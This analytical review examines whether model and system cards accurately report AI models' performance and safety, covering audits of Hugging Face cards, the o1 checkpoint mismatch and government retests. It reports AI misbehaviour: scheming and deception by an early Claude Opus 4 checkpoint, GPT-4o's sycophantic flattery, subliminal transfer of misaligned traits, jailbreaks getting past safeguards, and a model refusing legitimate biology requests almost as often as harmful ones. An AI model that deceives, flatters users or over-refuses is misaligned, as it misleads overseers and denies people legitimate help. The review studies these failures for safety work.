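If a small open-weight model refuses to discuss nerve agents, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or it may have inherited the refusals from its base model. It may also have learned to refuse through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output, or because another model graded its answers during training and rewarded refusals. Chae and colleagues call the lack of information about such influences a hidden heritage problem. The Hub has a metadata field for the base model, but developers rarely disclose the other influences in any standard way.

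The source of a behaviour affects where it is likely to fail. A model that learned to refuse from another model's English answers might not refuse in Korean. If two companies trained their models on answers from the same third model, both models may have the same weaknesses, so clean test results from the two are weaker evidence than clean results from two unrelated models.

Inspecting the training data might not reveal such an influence. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it also came to favour owls, although owls never appeared in the data. Broadly misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

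It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary development. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers cautioned that the traits they chose were simplistic and that the mechanism needs further study. The effect also appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same underlying model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. If that is right, a useful card would have to name the training method as well as the teacher. This is sometimes impossible because, as the same paper points out, OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works.

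Readers are unlikely to be able to work out a model's lineage themselves. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can identify from the weights whether two models are related, but mapping the whole Hub this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons. The methods also work poorly on distilled models, which can have a completely different architecture from their teachers.

Developers sometimes don't know their own model's limitations. The team that wrote the thorough risk section discussed in Tang and colleagues admitted that it knew too little about its base model to trace inherited limitations. Another developer saw no need to report bias because his training data were public, and thought somebody else was probably checking for it.

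Information about safety becomes scarcer as people modify models further. For *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), researchers collected 1,253 modified versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, and kept the 521 whose cards passed a keyword filter. A language model acting as judge found a description of the training method in 436 of those cards, but a mention of safety aims or measures in only 60. (Some authors copy the original model's card instead, which causes a different problem.)

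### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models. The developer would name the base model and its exact checkpoint, list any other models that influenced the training, and estimate how much of the data came from them. In a table, the developer would report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, in paraphrase, through role-play, over several messages and with jailbreaks. The developer would also give the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or another model graded the answers. The template also includes a statement that the results apply only to the specific release and checkpoint.

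A developer who filled all of this in honestly would give readers far more information than most cards do now. But the template makes benchmark results optional, on the principle of "provenance over benchmarks". Knowing a model's ancestry helps a reader interpret a refusal rate, but it can't replace one. The section on observed behaviour is "strongly recommended", but much of it is boxes to tick, including one for "Resists role-play jailbreaks". Like the phrase "may generate harmful content", a tick in that box gives neither the test nor the failure rate.

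The template is also long. One objection the paper considers is that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. The paper argues in response that model card readers are technically sophisticated. Interviews by Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this answers the objection. One active Hugging Face contributor complained about having to read "a very long page" and preferred to experiment with the model. Two developers who had worked hard on their bias and risk sections said hardly anyone responded.

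Selective reporting is the harder problem. Chae and colleagues acknowledge it and argue that developers will find it more difficult to report selectively if the safety card, use policy and licence must be consistent. This isn't very convincing, because the same developer usually chooses or writes all three, and they can be consistent even if they all refer to a test that nobody ran. The paper also suggests outside audits and checks by the hosting platform, which would do more to prevent selective reporting.

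The position paper argues for the template but reports no trial in which developers filled in the card or readers used it to choose a model. It also leaves open how to measure whether the whole scheme reduces misuse.

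## Stated and measured performance in 500 sentiment models

Someone has to run a model to find out whether the contents of its card are true, because counting the card's sections can't show this. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) ran 500 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Their abstract reports that about 88% of model authors overstate performance in their cards, but the results section supports a weaker claim.

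### How the audit worked

The team found 1,207 models on Hugging Face that sort text into these three classes, and kept the 500 most downloaded as of August 2024. Most of the 500 are obscure. The top 100 account for over 99.99% of the downloads of all 1,207, and some lower-ranked models, with names like "testing" and "twiiter_try13_fold2", appear to be experiments.

Four annotators compared each of the 500 cards with the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They recorded whether the card gave full, partial or no information for each element, and the majority rating became the final label. Information in the wrong section or in a linked paper counted as partial. The cards were as incomplete as those in other audits. About 80% lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

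The annotators also found that in 23% of cases the model outputs a code such as "LABEL_0", with no explanation of which sentiment the code stands for. A user who guesses wrong could classify complaints as praise.

The researchers then ran the models on three public datasets and on a new set of Reddit comments.

| Test set | Text | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TweetEval | Tweets | 59,899 |
| Amazon Multi Reviews | Product reviews | 126,000 |
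| Financial PhraseBank | Sentences from financial news | 4,846 |
| Reddit | Comments from ten forums about Asian countries | 1,000 |

The researchers scored each model by macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores across the classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right with the share of true cases of that class that it finds. A perfect model has a macro F1 of 1.

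### What the 88% counts

About 60% of the 500 models had no score in their cards. The team also left out 10% because they didn't report a macro F1 score and about 4% because they failed to run. The team doesn't report how many models remained, but it was about 130 if these groups don't overlap and about 200 if the 10% and the 4% are part of the 60%. So the finding applies to between 114 and 176 models, or 23% to 35% of the 500. The finding also counts models rather than authors, and about 30 of the 500 models come from a single account, cardiffnlp.

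A model counted as overstated if its F1 on the team's data was lower than the F1 in its card. The paper mentions no minimum gap, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.79 apparently counted as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

The bigger problem is that the two scores often came from different test data. Almost no model authors had specified their evaluation data, so Kadasi and colleagues used public datasets from similar domains as a proxy. They acknowledge that an author's dataset "may or may not be" one of theirs. A lower score on different data doesn't show that the author's figure was wrong, so "overstate" implies an error that the study could not detect.

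The audit was probably lenient where its data matched a model's own. The team scored the models on the complete datasets, including the parts meant for training. About 55 models were listed as trained on one of the three datasets, so much of the test text was already in their training data, which tends to raise a score.

The test was also unfair to models built for languages other than English. Judging by their names, about half of the 50 most-downloaded models are for languages such as German, Russian, Japanese and Arabic, but TweetEval and Financial PhraseBank are in English. The paper's main example of a popular model that performs poorly is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by F1 on the easiest tweets. A German model's score on English tweets does not seem to be evidence of whether its card was written honestly.

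Some of the 500 models don't do sentiment analysis. Several have "mnli" in their names, after a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models for that task also have three output classes, one of which is "neutral". They probably passed the team's filter because it searched output labels for words like "neutral".

The most dramatic result came from the Reddit test, where measured scores averaged 0.41, compared with an average of 0.74 reported in the cards. Random guessing among three equally common classes would score about 0.33. But the four students who labelled the comments often disagreed, which limits how well any model can score against their labels. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.46, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The 0.41 also seems to be an average over all 500 models,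 including those for other languages and those with no reported score.

The results support only a more modest claim, that a score on a sentiment model's card is a poor guide to how the model will do on someone else's text. The card's completeness is not much better as a guide, since its correlation with the model's F1 was never above 0.23, although its correlation with download rank was 0.62.

### How a true score can mislead

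Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of positive texts but only 60% of negative ones. Its author tests it on reviews, 90% of which are positive, and gets an accuracy of 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A company then uses it on messages to its complaints department, 80% of which are negative, and gets 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. The author's figure was correct, but accuracy fell because the company's messages were mostly negative. If the model card had given a separate score for each class, the company could have predicted this result.

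Labelling conventions have a similar effect. The instructions for the Reddit annotators include a sample sentence that calls a new phone amazing but its battery life disappointing, and they label it "negative". Another team might reasonably have chosen "neutral", and a model trained on that team's labels would be marked wrong on sentences like this even though it worked as intended.

The scoring method can change the result even when the data and the model's answers stay the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text.

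A card can prevent most of these misunderstandings by naming the dataset, the part used for testing, and the scoring method. If a card gives only "F1: 0.86", readers should assume that the model won't score much higher on any other test.

### Names that do not match the model

Differences in test data can't explain a wrong statement about what kind of model a repository contains. Model names on Hugging Face often include the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), and a configuration file gives the architecture and task in more detail. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where these descriptions conflict with each other or with the model.

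A mismatch can arise without any intent to mislead. Meta named its translation model "nllb" because it had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Other developers usually choose a new name when the architecture changes, so a reader could wrongly assume that nllb's architecture was new.

The researchers asked Hugging Face users how they spot a misnamed model. Of the 52 who answered, 69% read the card or other metadata in the repository, and 46% inspected or ran the model. Reading the card takes little effort but is a weak check, because the same person usually wrote both the name and the card.

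Jiang and colleagues therefore built DARA, a tool that loads a model, feeds it dummy input to trace how data passes through the layers, and predicts the model's labels from that structure. If the prediction differs from the uploader's label, the label may be wrong. In tests on 4,108 models, the best versions predicted the broad model type correctly 99% of the time, the exact architecture 72% of the time and the task 76% of the time. The team couldn't load another 2,212 models, which may be the ones that most need checking. Some lacked configuration files, and some came with custom code that the researchers didn't fully trust.

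These percentages measure how often DARA agreed with the uploaders' own labels, not how often it would catch a wrong one. Suppose 2% of models have a wrong label and DARA flags all of them. For model type, it would also flag about 1% of the correctly labelled models, so roughly two thirds of its warnings would be right. For exact architecture, it would flag 28% of them, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

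DARA has a more basic limit for safety, because it can accept the same labels for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and for a copy whose user has removed the refusals. Training a model to refuse changes its weights but normally not its layers, so the two can have the same architecture.

### Compressed models that are "as good as" the original

Developers often publish a compressed copy of a large model, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In the documentation, they typically promise "negligible degradation" or something similar. Singh collected 17 such claims from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation, and excluded one because the recorded quotation wasn't in the source.

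None of the other 16 sources stated in advance how large a drop in quality would count as negligible. None published the question-by-question results an outsider would need to repeat the comparison, although three published such results for other tests. Singh couldn't assess five of the claims numerically, mostly because the source left out basic information such as the number of questions or the original model's score.

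Ten of the other 11 had used enough questions to support a claim that the two models' scores were within two percentage points of each other, and the last was borderline. No source reported how often the two models' answers differed, so this result depends on Singh's estimate from similar comparisons. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. The 16 sources are too few to represent the field.

Question-by-question results are useful because gains and losses cancel out in an average. Singh gathered 1,707 public comparisons between original and compressed models. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right and 34 right that the original had got wrong, so about a third of the results changed while the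 score stayed the same.

How many questions a test needs depends on how often the models disagree:

number of questions ≈ 6.18 × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and m is the largest difference in accuracy the developer would call negligible. The formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero. In Singh's collection the median d was 12%, so a margin m of two percentage points requires about 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

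The same arithmetic works for refusals. Suppose a model and its compressed copy each comply with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 20 of these are the same requests. Both have a failure rate of 5%, yet the copy complies with 30 requests that the original refused. A filter built around the original's 50 failures would miss all 30. The two models' results differ on 6% of requests, so by the formula a test of this size can support a margin of about two points. With only 200 requests, the margin would be about four points, nearly as large as the 5% failure rate.

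### Retests of safety claims

There seems to be no audit of safety claims like the one Kadasi and colleagues attempted for F1 scores. One obstacle is that developers of open-weight models publish few safety figures that anyone could check. Government institutes have started to measure the models themselves. The most useful example is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The report compares the Chinese company's published claims about its open-weight model with CAISI's own results.

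| Subject | What Z.ai published | What CAISI found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and mathematics | Scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 | Reproduced both |
| Coding | A level between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Well below the older Opus 4.6 on a new, non-public test |
| Cyberattack ability | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Resistance to hijacking | No results | No success for any of the public attacks |
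| Refusal of dangerous requests | No results | Mixed, depending on the request |

The specific scores held up, but the broad comparison failed on a test the model can't have seen in training. Z.ai had published nothing about the three subjects closest to safety that CAISI could check.

The refusal results show the same problem as the sentiment scores. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks where it had to work as an agent to develop an exploit for a known software flaw. A card that reported only the first test would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model would help with an attack.

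Setup affected CAISI's results too. Mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to offer that version to users. It reproduced the two published scores partly to check that compression hadn't significantly harmed performance. This was a sensible check for serious errors, but it can't establish that the two versions behave alike. By Singh's estimate, a two-point margin on GPQA typically takes about 749 questions, and GPQA-Diamond has 198.

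Another government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is less informative about refusals because it mostly measures what that model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, can do. UK AISI and CAISI also report that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests.

The closest thing to a retest of a stated safety claim concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques usually got past the safeguards in simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the findings. Z.ai's statement gave no refusal rate,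 so it would be true even of a model that rejected only a few malicious requests.

CAISI isn't a neutral party either. When NIST announced CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its tests and comparisons. But the GLM-5.2 assessment includes findings in the model's favour, such as its resistance to hijacking, which CAISI would have had little reason to publish if it only wanted to discredit the model.

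Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to prompts about biological research, ranks models by Youden's J, which here equals the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all the models tested but a J close to zero, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of request. Whether that makes it unsafe depends on which aspect of safety is being assessed. A model that refuses everything gives no help to a bioterrorist, but biologists can't use it either and may switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

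Retesters also have to choose a grader. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, replacing one grading model with another raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. The two graders agreed on whether an answer was a refusal at least 97.9% of the time, so a published refusal rate should be easier to check than a published rate of unsafe compliance. An auditor who got 17.4% where a card reported 6.4% would need to rule out a difference between graders before accusing the developer of overstating the model's safety.

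## Cards that describe a different version of the model

An auditor's result can also differ from the developer's because the two tested different versions of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and a developer may run its slowest safety tests on one checkpoint and release a later one. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with its reasoning model o1.

### The o1 system card

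OpenAI (2024) released o1 and its system card on 5 December. Several scores in the card were puzzling because o1 did worse than o1-preview, the early version released in September.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 in the system card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 25% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 16% | 13% |
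| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| Winning a medal in data-science contests (MLE-bench) | 37% | about 24% |

OpenAI gave the explanation in one sentence of the card's chapter on severe risks, where it wrote that the o1 tested there was "a near-final, post-mitigation model". That model had gone through safety training but wasn't the version that users got. Elsewhere the company warned that figures for the live model "may vary slightly". It did not say which version it used to test refusals and jailbreaks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with "an earlier checkpoint", and the US and UK AI safety institutes worked with "a version of the o1 model".

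*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who said the company ran the severe-risk tests on a checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released model. Roon wasn't sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better, and advised people to try the model and "mostly ignore evaluations and such".

The main objection from thezvi was that a system card is supposed to establish, before release, whether a model has dangerous abilities, and results from a weaker checkpoint can't do that. OpenAI described its severe-risk results as a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might reveal more abilities. Testing a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further, but someone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had tested o1 pro, a more powerful version. On 11 December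 he asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

### OpenAI's correction

On 19 December OpenAI revised the card, adding a section on the scope of testing and naming the two checkpoints it had tested (OpenAI, 2024). It had used the 5 December release for the tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias. It had used "o1-near-final-checkpoint" for red teaming, in which outside experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for the tests of severe risks. The two checkpoints shared a base model and differed by "incremental post-training improvements", including better format and instruction following. OpenAI had therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable", but it published no comparison of the two.

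This argument is reasonable for abilities that depend mostly on knowledge, because a little extra training in following instructions is unlikely to teach a model much virology. It is weaker for hacking. In the same card, OpenAI attributed the gap on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, a skill the company then improved in o1, so the released o1 would probably have scored higher than the model in the table.

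Higher scores might not have changed OpenAI's decision to release o1. OpenAI rated o1's hacking ability "low", the same rating it had given o1-preview, which scored higher. Its safety framework at the time allowed it to release any model rated "medium" or below after safety training, so a "high" rating would have blocked the release. The ratings for hacking and autonomy were two levels below that, and those for persuasion and for chemical and biological weapons were one level below. According to thezvi, o1 might deserve a "medium" in more areas, but he would have been surprised by a "high". He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a developer to rate a dangerous model too low.

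The original card was vague enough to mislead even careful readers. thezvi guessed from METR's strong results that METR had tested the final o1, although the card mentions an earlier checkpoint. He also concluded that the refusal tests had not been run on the released model, but the correction contradicts this. He had written a whole draft before he realised that many of the results weren't about the released o1.

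The correction is itself inconsistent. According to the new section, the tests of o1's chain of thought (its written reasoning) used the 5 December release. But for the main test, a search for signs of deception, OpenAI describes running its monitor on answers from o1-preview. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them. The card presents this as a result for o1, although it probably applies to o1-preview, the September model.

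OpenAI launched a newer o1 on 17 December, and according to a footnote, the card doesn't cover that version or any later update. The card therefore applied to the newest o1 for 12 days. Two days after the launch, OpenAI issued the correction clarifying which tests had used the earlier version. The web version of the card still gives 5 December as the date of its last update.

### The o3-mini card

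OpenAI (2025) did better eight weeks later with the card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The card named both checkpoints from the start and listed the results carried over from the earlier one.

| Tests | Version of o1 | Version of o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, jailbreaks and bias | Released | Released |
| Red teaming | Near-final | Near-final |
| Severe risks | Near-final | Released, except for two persuasion tests |

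All the o3-mini results that OpenAI carried over came from tests involving people. The two persuasion tests used human judges, and the red teaming included a public contest in which participants' attempts to jailbreak the model succeeded 3.6% of the time on average. A company can rerun an automated test far more quickly than it can reassemble participants, so it is sensible to rerun only the automated tests if the late changes to the model are small. OpenAI again offered only its own judgement that they were. It could easily have supported that judgement by running its automated refusal and jailbreak tests on both checkpoints and publishing both sets of scores.

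In Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the early version looked worse than the final one. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found the early version so inclined to scheme and deceive that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice and reported that later training had largely fixed the problem. Because Anthropic identified the version Apollo tested, readers can tell that the warning doesn't apply directly to the released model, and that the reassurance about the released model comes from Anthropic, not Apollo.

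### Updates after release

Companies often change hosted models after launch without renaming them. OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini provide a rare measurement of the effect, because both use the version of GPT-4o that was live at the time of testing as a comparison. The tests below, which were the same in both cards, measure whether a model obeys its higher-ranking instructions when someone tries to trick it.

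| GPT-4o's task | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold a maths answer, as the system message orders | 33% | 62% |
| Withhold a maths answer, as the developer orders | 58% | 67% |
| Keep a phrase secret from the user | 74% | 87% |
| Keep a phrase secret from the developer | 82% | 73% |

OpenAI explained that it had trained GPT-4o to respect this ranking of instructions since publishing the o1 card. Most scores rose, but one fell by nine points. On the first test, o1's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 62 points to 33, although o1's score was the same in both cards. Anyone who relied on the December card in February would have thought GPT-4o much easier to trick than it was.

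The best-known harmful update came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later wrote that its automated tests and its trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.

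GPT-4o's system card dated from August 2024, so it couldn't help anyone understand the new behaviour. A new card with the usual tests would also have missed the problem. OpenAI included a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 card in August 2025. Its newer web page for ongoing safety results could address the problem of outdated cards more directly, as long as each figure comes with a date and the exact model version.

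### Weights and documentation on Hugging Face

Outsiders can't see each change to a hosted model, but a Hugging Face repository keeps a public history of changes to its files. If a developer overwrites the weights there, people who download the model by name will normally get the new weights, even if the card hasn't changed.

In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined the histories of 52,227 language models. They counted 1.28 million file changes, including 524,419 to weights and about 137,000 to documentation. Only 3,471 of the models (6.6%) had a version number in their names. Even these version numbers are a poor guide to what changed, because the kinds of change in a new major version, such as v2, did not differ significantly from those in a minor one, such as v1.1.

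The abstract says that 40.87% of changes to weights are not reflected in a model's version name or documentation, but in the paper's results that figure is the share of all file changes that involved weights. The researchers don't report matching each change in weights to an edit of the card, so we can't use the figure to work out how many changes went undocumented.

The same results contain a second error. They state that 32.81% of models had changes to weights and 25.81% had changes to documentation. But the shares for all five file types add up to exactly 100%, which makes no sense for shares of models, since one repository usually contains several types. The paper's averages of 12 weight changes and 4 documentation changes per affected model imply that about 84% of models had changes to weights and 65% had changes to documentation. If so, at least about 9,000 models had changes to their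 weights but not their documentation. Many of them probably never had a card, so their documentation was missing rather than stale.

Two other studies of commit histories reached different but compatible findings on whether developers update weights and cards together. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) grouped the files that developers often edit in the same commit. Across more than 380,000 models, weights were grouped with configuration files and separately from cards. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) reported that updates to weights are "frequently accompanied" by changes to the card. Neither study gives a percentage. The 2023 study's method puts each file in only one group, so it could separate weights from cards even if developers often edited them together.

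The later study also found that 40% of the commits developers made more than a week after the previous one were for documentation, a higher share than at shorter intervals. A language model sorted the commits by type, and the researchers refined its instructions until it agreed closely with their own labels on samples of 35. Some developers evidently return to their cards, but a card they correct after several weeks may have misled people in the meantime.

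Sometimes the correction is on another website. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub, a site for building software, and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped only in part, and one site often became inactive while work continued on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face.

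One example is an Indonesian version of the language model BERT. Its developer created the Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and didn't update it until 22 September. During July and August, the GitHub repository received updates to the model card, corrected model names, a change to the base model in the code and a new training script. The developer later copied only a few of these changes to Hugging Face, so some of the information there remained outdated or incomplete.

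Ajibode and colleagues compared only the timing of commits, in two-week periods, and did not check whether the content matched, so the 39.4% is not the share of families with stale cards. A developer who makes the training code run faster, for example, has no reason to edit the model card. Two repositories may also contradict each other even if both are active in the same two-week period.

### Why an undocumented change proves little

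A model card can still be accurate when the weights have changed and the card has not, because many weight changes are routine. Some training programs upload the weights after every training step, so a repository can accumulate hundreds of changes before the model is finished. A card that describes the final version is correct even if nobody edited it during training. Castaño and colleagues found a median of 3 commits per model, while one repository had 97,237, and they attribute most of the abnormally large counts to automatic uploads.

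Developers also tend to work in bursts. The average gap between commits was 52.6 days, but the median was 27 minutes. If a developer uploads the weights and writes the card half an hour later, the commit history shows two separate changes, even though the card was out of date only briefly.

Other changes affect the file but not the model's behaviour. SFconvertbot, one of the most active contributors on Hugging Face, is a program that converts weights to a safer file format. Ajibode and colleagues detected changes by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Converting the same weights to a new format changes the hash, but the model should give the same answers.

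Even when the weights have changed, some of the card may still be true. More training doesn't change the licence, and it may not change the refusal rate. An edited card isn't necessarily up to date, since the developer may only have fixed a typo or added a citation.

Readers can use the history to choose which cards to check, but someone has to run the model to find out whether a claim is out of date. This is easier on Hugging Face than with a hosted product, because old versions of the files usually remain available. A reader can download the weights from before and after the change and run the card's test on both. Developers can help by labelling a saved version, such as "v1.0", and putting that label next to each result, or by using a cryptographic signature to tie the result to an exact file.

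### A card copied to a fine-tuned model

The mismatch can be larger when someone else changes the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually to suit it to a particular job. Suppose a company publishes a model called Base and reports in its card that the model complied with 8 of 200 harmful requests, or 4%. A small firm fine-tunes Base on customer-service conversations, uploads the result as Helper, and copies Base's card without testing Helper.

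| Claim in the copied card | Status for Helper |
| --- | --- |
| The architecture and number of weights | Probably still true |
| The licence | True if the original licence requires it to carry over |
| The training data | Incomplete, since it omits the conversations |
| "We tested this model on 200 harmful requests" | False, since nobody tested Helper |
| A 4% rate of harmful compliance | Unknown |

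Now suppose an outsider runs the same 200 requests on Helper and it complies with 30 of them, or 15%. The 4% figure is still correct for Base, but it became misleading when the firm attached it to Helper. Helper's commit history would not reveal this, because the firm uploaded the weights and the card on the same day and never changed either.

The copied figure shows that Helper started from a model that refused most harmful requests, but it contains no information about what the fine-tuning did. The firm would have copied the figure whether or not Helper kept its original refusal rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If 60% of models like Helper keep their original rate, a reader should be 60% confident that Helper did, both before and after seeing the figure.

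The firm could have avoided the problem with one sentence, such as "These results are for Base, and we have not tested Helper." Developers probably don't usually copy a whole card, since modified models tend to have much shorter cards than their originals. But a shorter card can still contain the original's test scores.

Research on fine-tuning suggests that copied safety scores will tend to be too favourable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples can undo much of a model's refusal training, and that ordinary, harmless data also weakened it, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated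 to programming.

The damage varies with the model, the data and the training settings, and mixing safety examples into the new data can reduce it. A firm like Helper's may therefore have done no damage, but it can't know this without a test. Until someone runs one, the original model's refusal rate is closer to a best case than to an estimate for the modified version.

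## Frontier developers' reports on biological and chemical risk

A model card can report accurate scores for the right version of a model and still contain a conclusion that the scores don't support. This matters most in the sections of system cards on biological and chemical weapons, because companies use those sections to explain why a model is safe enough to release. Typically, the company gives the model exam questions about laboratory work or dangerous pathogens and judges from the scores whether the model could help someone make a weapon. An outsider can check that judgement only if the company describes the exam and explains its reasoning.

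### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what a description of a chemical or biological test should include. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities (elicitation), how the model performed, how that compares with people's performance, and how the results are interpreted. Developers can use the checklist to write a report, and outsiders can use it to judge one. It covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and not red teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

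Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had also worked on STREAM, so this is not an independent test of whether the standard covers the right things. The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. They were also among the most detailed reports available, and other developers probably disclosed less.

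The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind no more than 5 of 19.

A report that combined the best practices from every developer's report would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues highlight three things the companies left out: sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed their conclusions.

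Two of the three researchers scored most of the tests independently, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. Counting criteria also gives them equal weight, though a reader needs to know what score would have counted as dangerous more than how the company recruited its human experts.

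### From a virology score to a conclusion about risk

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests the ability to fix problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the finding of "no improvement" applied to only one format of the test. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format had reached a ceiling and could no longer separate the two models. That is possible, although 59% would be a low ceiling, and OpenAI had also used an earlier, slightly different set of questions.

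The choice of format also affects the comparison with people. Experts score about 22% on the harder version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), so o3 scored twice as high as they did. Setting the experts' 22% against o3's 59% on the easier version would exaggerate its lead. (Reed and colleagues make this kind of comparison themselves in a chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they say so in the caption.)

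A reader trying to get from the score to a conclusion needs to see each of these steps.

| Step | What the reader needs | What is known for o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | How the skill could help someone cause harm | Troubleshooting is part of making a pathogen in a laboratory |
| Test | Format, number of questions, a sample | One correct answer to each question; no sample |
| Model | Version, safeguards, tools, number of attempts | No full account of elicitation |
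| Score | An average and its margin of error | 59%, with no labelled confidence interval |
| Comparison | Experts' score in the same format | 44% for o3 and about 22% for experts, in the harder format |
| Threshold | The score that would have changed the conclusion | Not stated |
| Conclusion | The judgement and the evidence for it | Close to OpenAI's "High" risk level, but below it |

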